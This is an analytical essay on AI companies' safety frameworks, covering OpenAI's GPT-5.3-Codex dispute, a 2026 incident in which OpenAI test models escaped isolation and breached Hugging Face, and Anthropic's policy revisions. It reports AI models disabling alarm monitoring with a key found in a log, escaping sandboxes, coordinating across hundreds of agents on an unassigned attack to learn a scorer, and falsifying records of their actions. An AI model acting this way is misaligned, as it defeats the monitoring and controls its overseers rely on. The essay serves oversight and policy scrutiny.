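OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains both the classification that started the dispute and the company's defence. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman announced the model as the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but according to the card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The model was the first to meet the company's pass marks on all three of its main hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out the High level and treated the model as High as a precaution, "activating the associated safeguards".

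OpenAI describes most of those safeguards at length, and the ones it describes are aimed at people misusing the model. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up automated monitoring of conversations, and planned to restrict or ban accounts that misused the model. Customers who made heavy use of the riskier functions would have to prove their identity.

Near the end of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity capability needed misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability was combined with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

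OpenAI did have some protection against its own model. It had begun monitoring internally deployed models five months earlier, and the system now covered all internal use of Codex through standard software. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could detect harmful actions but not stop them. OpenAI took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency towards misalignment, but acknowledged that the monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. That acknowledgement made it hard for the company to argue that it had met the disputed requirement anyway.

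OpenAI also did not argue that its internal use was too small to count as "large-scale", a term the framework does not define. That would have been difficult to argue, because the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment, according to a company post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The team did this before the public release, so if the framework required the safeguards, it may well have required them before February 5. Outsiders cannot work out the date because they don't know when internal use became large-scale or when OpenAI first had reason to think the model might be High.

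The Midas Project's allegation was public within days. SB 53 had taken effect in January, so the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own rules. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both sides on February 10. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

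OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had been through the company's full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI based this conclusion on proxy evaluations, and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed it.

Several critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into it and found the company's explanations unconvincing, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thought the passage plainly had no condition, and that a rule without one was the better policy.

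The critics have the better interpretation of the safeguards column, but calling the framework as a whole "unambiguous" goes too far. Stein-Perlman had read it closely, with no product launch at stake, and could not tell what it meant. It's still fair to blame OpenAI for the confusion, because it wrote the text, had ten months to correct it, and explained its intended meaning only in the document where it announced the release. Outsiders can't check what a company privately meant by a rule, and the rule doesn't constrain the company much if it can settle the meaning when a model is ready to ship.

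In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later account for the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a release. OpenAI's interpretation therefore prevailed in practice, whether or not it was right.

Mowshowitz also made an argument that does not depend on how one reads the table. Even if the safeguards are required only when a model combines High cyber capability with autonomy, OpenAI still had to decide what to do when it could not tell whether the model was autonomous. It had treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule that out, a decision Mowshowitz praised. But it treated the absence of evidence of autonomy as enough to go ahead. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should apply the same caution to autonomy.

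He overstates the case slightly in writing that OpenAI admitted it could not rule out High capability in autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests for the ability and no evidence that the model had it, and its framework does not define a High level of autonomy. But a company without a robust test probably could not rule the ability out. The framework does not specify what happens in that situation, so OpenAI could choose the less demanding option without contradicting the text.

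Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised Anthropic for the ad hoc way it decided to release Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex. Calvin agreed with the criticism and asked why it did not apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's decision about autonomy. In both cases, company staff had to use their own judgement because their tests were no longer conclusive.

Mowshowitz also saw an unfortunate incentive in the affair, since a company that had promised and disclosed less would have been harder to accuse. OpenAI faced a legal complaint partly because it had adopted a stronger commitment than it had to, and partly because it had been candid. The critics took much of their evidence from the card, including the note about ambiguity and the admission about monitoring.

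### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

The critics had to look at test results, most of them in OpenAI's system card, to determine what GPT-5.3-Codex was able to do, because arguing about wording could not settle that question.

OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had neither robust evaluations nor thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies and named one, Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of this benchmark, up from 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and compared with 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

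A high score on command-line tasks does not show that a model could run a cyberattack by itself. But OpenAI had not specified what score would suggest that it could, so it is unclear what result would have changed the company's mind. The Midas Project's argument from benchmarks has a similar weakness. The group pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for autonomous task completion, but this shows only that the model was ahead of its competitors, not that it had reached a particular level. Even a time horizon in hours would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI had not said how many hours counted as long-range.

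The cyber range was closer to the ability in question. In this test, the model attacks simulated computer networks and must plan, find weaknesses and combine them to reach a goal. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios (80%), while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight (53%). Part of the difference comes from four scenarios that OpenAI had just added. The older model failed all four, and the newer one passed two. On the other 11 scenarios, the pass rate still improved clearly, from 73% to 91%.

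OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and counted a single success as a pass, so these percentages don't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. With 16 independent attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten will pass a scenario about 81% of the time. The result is good evidence that the model can sometimes complete a whole attack on a simulated network, but weak evidence that it can do so reliably. The networks also had no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones.

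OpenAI's comments on the cyber range gave the critics more material. In one scenario, the model had to control a compromised machine over an unreliable connection, probing and waiting to find out which channels worked. OpenAI had not seen an earlier model coordinate this reliably. It concluded that the overall results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". Later in the card, it wrote that it had no evidence of the long-range autonomy that would make the model dangerous inside the company. Both statements can be true, since a model can improve and still fall short of that level, but without a threshold a reader can't tell how far short it fell.

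Another scenario is relevant to the danger in the table's risk column, that a model could get around monitoring. The model set off too many alarms, and the test stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model kept trying similar things without success, and the final results count the scenario as a failure. OpenAI had told the model to attack the network, so this isn't evidence that it would turn against the company, but it does show that the model could sometimes disable the kind of monitoring needed to detect such behavior.

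The card also includes evidence from outside testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. They found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). This is long-range work by any ordinary standard. OpenAI does not report how much the centre's experts guided the model, so it is unclear whether the work was also autonomous.

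Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another AI model in a set of short tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human specialists. Apollo did not test whether the model could hide its sabotage under realistic monitoring, and it found low rates of covert deception, similar to those of earlier models. Apollo warned that gains in sabotage ability may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's case for leaving out the misalignment safeguards rested largely on such an argument.

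The best evidence for OpenAI's position came from Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version of the model. Irregular's CyScenarioBench requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, choosing between options and recovering when something goes wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, the model often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions, and the testers had to restart it, which suggests that it still needed human direction.

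CyScenarioBench fits OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy much more closely than Terminal-Bench does, and the model's score of zero is hard to dismiss. The score would be more informative if the card gave the number of challenges or described how far the model got before it failed. Under OpenAI's own standard for elicitation, one failed test cannot establish that the model lacks the ability.

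On balance, the evidence neither shows that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy nor rules it out, so the model belongs in the last row of the table above, where the choice of interpretation matters. Under the critics' interpretation, OpenAI had to rely on one of its other four claims, and it had already conceded that its monitoring was inadequate. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the framework left the decision open.

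OpenAI could close this gap by requiring the safeguards unless its tests rule out long-range autonomy. Uncertainty would then lead to more protection, as it already did for hacking ability. The drawback is that OpenAI would sometimes restrict or closely supervise a model that its researchers could safely have used freely. The change would also give the company a reason to develop a better test, since convincing evidence that a model lacks this autonomy would let OpenAI drop the safeguards.

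### After February

The condition came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Johnston recalled that in February OpenAI had answered his group's complaint by denying that its model had long-range autonomy. He argued that the models in the new incident clearly had it, "so where are the safeguards now". These models reportedly worked on their own for days, which makes OpenAI's February defence harder to use for them. But they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident does not show that OpenAI had misjudged the earlier model.

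California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is responsible for enforcing SB 53. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). By early September he had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to a POLITICO report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office is not known to have announced any finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

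## The Hugging Face incident: rules written for release, not for testing

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a model that OpenAI was releasing. Five months later, in July 2026, a far more serious problem arose in the company's internal tests. Models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and hacked four other services, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Nobody at OpenAI had directed them to do so.

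Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, played a smaller part.

It is unclear which of OpenAI's rules applied to the research model, because most duties in the Preparedness Framework begin when OpenAI deploys a model. The Critical threshold is the main exception, so outside experts first asked whether the models had crossed it.

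### Whether the models reached Critical

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two alternative conditions:

- **Zero-day condition:** with tools but without human intervention, the model can find zero-days (flaws unknown to a system's makers) "of all severity levels" and write working exploits for them, in many hardened real-world critical systems.
- **Novel-attack condition:** given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

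Development must then stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". The framework does not contain this standard. Its appendices describe safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

On July 25 Nolan reported that several experts thought the models might already have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the research model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the models met the criteria on a plain reading, since they had worked independently for a weekend and combined several zero-days. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold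 worked.

Johnston also acknowledged that OpenAI might disagree, because "of all severity levels" could mean that a model must be able to find even the most serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. It was unclear whether the flaws in this incident were that serious.

His caveat affects only the zero-day condition, which is also hard to apply here because it requires success against many critical systems. The models are known to have broken into only a handful of services, not all of them obviously critical. The novel-attack condition fits the incident better. It has no severity requirement, and OpenAI's table gives the use of new zero-days as an example of a novel operation. The models also had less guidance than the condition allows, because nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The main doubt is whether Hugging Face counts as a "hardened"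 target, a term the framework does not define.

Another problem is that the framework defines Critical by what "a model" can do, without specifying whether hundreds of cooperating copies count. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, each a running copy of a model working on a task with tools. It also found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. If cooperating copies count, a test that scores each agent separately could seriously understate the danger.

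OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification and does not appear to have done so since. It was already treating GPT-5.6 as High. In its August 26 account, OpenAI gave no level for the research model, although it acknowledged that without sufficient safeguards its models "can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems". On September 1, OpenAI called Astra, which had not been involved in the attack, the first model it was designating as Critical. It had therefore not designated either of the July models as Critical by then, and it has not published its reasons. The critics have a good case under the novel-attack condition, but outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing how OpenAI interprets "hardened" and "a model".

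### Duties that begin with deployment

The classification mattered because the framework requires much less during development if a model is only High. For cybersecurity, the duties at each stage are:

| Stage | Model at High | Model at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, then safeguards throughout development |
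| Large-scale internal deployment | Security controls and misalignment safeguards | Safeguards sufficient for a Critical model |
| Release | Security controls and misuse safeguards | Safeguards sufficient for a Critical model |

The July incident happened during testing. OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model at High. In November, OpenAI used "internal deployment" to mean employees using a model for practical work and treated research and testing as a separate stage, which is also the more natural meaning. A critic could still argue that the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started were a large-scale internal deployment and so required the safeguards. If the November meaning is right, OpenAI did not breach the rule, but the framework had a large gap. OpenAI could test the hacking ability of a model without any of the misalignment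 safeguards that the same model would require when staff used it.

The critics' February interpretation of that rule would not have closed the gap, because the rule applied only to internal deployment, even without a condition about autonomy.

Two other provisions could have extended protection to the tests. OpenAI must select a version of a model to assess during development if it forecasts a potentially severe risk before release. It must also add safeguards during development if it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. Both provisions depend on OpenAI's forecasts. Constantin reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring this model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

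Models also have the fewest restraints during testing, because good elicitation requires a version that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI ran the July tests without the full safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same benchmark.

Leaving those protections on would have made the results understate what an attacker could get out of the model, so the company needed safeguards outside the model, such as stronger isolation and live monitoring. The tests were meant to determine which safeguards the models would need at release, so a rule that depends on the results cannot protect anyone during testing.

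OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It said it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on any of the July tests.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring system might well have prevented the break-in. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through it, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay probably overstates how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.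 Even so, the alert could have come many hours later and still preceded the breach.

Part of the failure may also have been a breach of OpenAI's own rules. The security controls for High models apply during development and include isolating workloads, watching security logs continuously and responding quickly to incidents. An internal team had noticed an agent gaining forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the agents' activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Whether this fell short of the written controls depends on what internal records show and on whether OpenAI considered the research model High.

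### The investigation by METR and Redwood

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and published a joint report on August 26.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, a motive created by the test.

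The investigators also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI's framework lists logging every action in an uneditable database as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, but such a log is of little use if its entries are false when they are recorded.

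Wijk and colleagues could not examine most of the governance questions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned repairs, or the later compromise of its research network. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

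The terms also let OpenAI redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its experiments. The three also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The disclosure suggests that readers should trust the factual findings more than the report's tone.

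OpenAI responded to some of the outside experts' criticism. When they pointed out that their data was incomplete, the company invited them back and gave them a fuller set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

A LessWrong commenter on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have access similar to what the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, under legal compulsion if necessary. METR also wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges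 that this could take weeks or months. Such an inquiry would have covered the repairs that OpenAI kept out of scope in August.

### New practices and an unfinished framework

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together "across training and deployment". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but the revision it described addresses the gap the incident exposed.

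The company also disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

This was narrower than the halt the framework requires for a Critical model. OpenAI had determined only that Astra might be Critical, and some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security. The framework's wording may allow such work to continue even on a model that is definitely Critical, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. Outsiders couldn't judge whether OpenAI complied without knowing when it had specified them.

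OpenAI changed its monitoring rules more substantially. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. These requirements apply to tests whether or not the company has forecast a severe risk, so they would have covered the July incident.

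On September 1, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical under its April 2025 framework, which it had expected to update first. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had not committed to making the update. But it meant that OpenAI was deciding what a Critical model required when it already had one.

On September 20, with the new measures in place, the isolation failed again and a model in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The detection is better evidence for the monitoring than the replay of the July incident, because the system had to detect something new.

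OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Developers would have to argue that a training run was safe before continuing it, whereas the 2025 framework mostly takes effect only after a forecast or test result shows danger. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

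OpenAI's November 18 account of its safety reviews between research, internal use and release is the closest thing to a replacement so far. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. But the account says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. It is also a blog post describing current practice, so OpenAI could presumably change that practice without the internal review required to amend the framework. The company's separate Frontier Governance Framework says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development.

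OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described OpenAI's tests in terms that match the 2025 text. OpenAI did update its Model Spec on October 29, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but that document sets out how models should behave and does not replace the framework.

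OpenAI has meanwhile proposed that companies across the industry prove they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such a limit could apply before a model is deployed, which would help with the gap in the present framework. But OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures it has published for its own models. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

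### What outsiders had found before July

Outside experts had already found part of the problem. Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that OpenAI's framework rarely called for misalignment safeguards, and the dispute in February 2026 was about whether OpenAI had to apply them to internal use. The Future of Life Institute recommended that the company assess the risks of internal deployment before deploying models internally. SaferAI found weak safeguards against loss of control in every framework it scored.

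These criticisms concerned either frameworks in general or models that employees were using. None singled out testing as the dangerous stage, although the evidence was in OpenAI's published framework. It applies to a "new or updated deployment", and its table ties both misuse and misalignment safeguards for High models to deployment. A careful reader could have asked in April 2025 what protected OpenAI and everyone else while OpenAI tested a model with its refusals removed.

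The answer would have seemed less urgent to a reader who did not expect a model to escape its test. There were some public hints that one might. GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, had disabled an alarm system in a simulated attack. But that was far less serious than hundreds of agents attacking a real company, which even specialists did not expect. Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

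Other facts came out only because of the incident. Nobody could have learned from the published documents that OpenAI's monitors did not run on these tests, or that staff had seen an agent reach the internet in May. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex could even have falsely reassured readers, because it reported that monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard software. Outsiders also did not know that the agents had cooperated, and OpenAI itself had not understood the significance of that cooperation.

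A reviewer inside the company could have found the problem without predicting any of this, just by asking for a list of the runs that OpenAI was not monitoring. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards "during training and internal use", as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. By then California had sued the company, citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

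## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: commitments that can be rewritten

OpenAI's rules did not cover the tests in which its models escaped. The weakness of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is that the company can change it. Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023, and outsiders found several important changes by comparing versions.

The policy began as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. Anthropic called the tiers of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

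The commitment to pause always had an exception, which GovAI has traced through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate in that case.

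In the same revision, Anthropic changed how it treats a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. This ability had been a trigger for stricter safeguards, but it became a "checkpoint" that only prompts further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. That may well be correct. But a company can get out of an if-then commitment by changing either the trigger or the safeguards, and a reader who watches only the safeguards will miss changes to the triggers.

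### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used ASL-3 safeguards for the first time because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had dropped a commitment in its 2023 policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Keeping that commitment would have ensured that Anthropic defined the ASL-4 standard before it had a model that needed it. According to Lovely, the policy in force in May 2025 did not publicly define ASL-4.

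An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also included "warning sign evaluations", which were still missing. A reader raised another possible defence, that Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Anthropic had launched the model under the stricter standard as a precaution, which its policy allowed.

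Lovely is right that Anthropic did not deliver everything it had promised, but it did not breach the May 2025 policy because it had removed the promise seven months earlier. The removal was easy to miss because Anthropic's main version history did not mention it, and a reader had to open a marked-up PDF to find it. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards before it deleted the references to them in 2026.

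Anthropic made the other change on May 14, eight days before the release, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. This standard determines which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called this a minor revision. When a reader brought it up, Lovely said he thought it was a bigger retreat than the one in his article.

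How significant the change was depends on how many employees have access to systems that process model weights, which Anthropic has not published. It counts all of them as sophisticated insiders, and they could be a few people or most of the technical staff. Anthropic argued that theft contributes little to the danger of novices making weapons, and a novice would find it easier to misuse the product than to steal the model. But someone else might steal the model for other reasons and spread it. Criminal hackers also often get in through an employee's account, so it is hard to keep them out without protecting against what that employee could do.

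The timing raised the suspicion that Anthropic had not met the old standard and lowered it to avoid a breach. Anthropic may have complied through temporary measures, but outsiders cannot tell. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who had worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 with the policy as his main focus, gave a partial answer in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that some people had thought ASL-3 security was meant to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had thought it was not. He considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. The amended footnote matches the easier goal.

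### Version 3.0 and what remains of the pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains the general commitment to pause. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but it moved stricter ones for more capable models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to protect model weights from state-level attackers.

Two new kinds of document are meant to compensate. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats from staff and models. Anthropic says these are public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. In April, it reported that it had met two of them by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching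 a project is much easier than making it succeed, and outsiders cannot read the internal report. Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

The other new document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal model that poses significant additional risks, including at least those that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, but it may still go ahead. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026, with one appendix redacted. It is more than 100 pages long and describes how the company monitors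 internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool.

A duty to delay survives in an appendix on competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress, and it depends on what other companies are doing:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
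| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor is careless | No |
| The evidence about competitors is unclear | Not automatically; Anthropic uses its best judgement |

Under the old exception, Anthropic had to show that a competitor was careless before it could relax its safeguards. Now it has to delay only if there is good evidence that it is ahead or that its competitors are careful. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell. It also considers careless competition likely enough to prepare for, so the third row may matter most.

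Anthropic still promises some safeguards regardless of what competitors do, such as its filters against biological misuse. GovAI also found that the policy does not make clear whether Anthropic would pause if it could no longer provide these safeguards, for instance because attackers had found a lasting way around the filters.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the competitive argument in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism. "We felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training," he said, and he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

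The old policy already had an exception that let Anthropic proceed if a less careful rival caught up, so competition alone doesn't explain the rewrite. Karnofsky considered keeping the exception until Anthropic needed it, but leaned against this because he doubted that invoking it would alarm anyone. A company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that stopped work during such a period would seem to be raising a false alarm. He feared that if it invoked the exception and carried on instead, other developers would learn that they could drop their own commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

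Karnofsky also argued that the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but did not think it had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

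Outsiders could suspect this pressure but could hardly have documented it. The admission helped Karnofsky's case for the change, which he had been pushing for about a year, but it is also embarrassing for his employer. The admission doesn't necessarily support his remedy. The pressure arises because the people who assess a model work for the company that a finding would burden. Anthropic reduced that burden. It could instead have handed the assessment to an outside evaluator, which would have dealt with the bias but would not have made the required security any more achievable. Some pressure remains under version 3.0, since declaring a model highly capable can still lead to an outside review, and to a delay if Anthropic is ahead.

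Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some good. He believes Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks without it, because that work required many busy teams to cooperate and a public goal made them do so. He thinks most of their motivation came from the goal and little from the threat of a pause, so the Roadmap can work the same way. He acknowledges that this is an open question, and that nothing in version 3.0 forces a company to write a good Roadmap or Risk Report.

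### The critics' case

Some critics cared less about whether the change was wise than about what Anthropic had led people to expect. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. The commenter argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at will. A defender of the policy answered that the text had clearly stated the conditions for a pause, that it could always change, and that the main hope had been for regulation to follow. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, though in the post he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. *A Matter of Trust*, a separate post on *Anthropic Responsible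 Scaling Policy v3*, also asks how much the company benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned.

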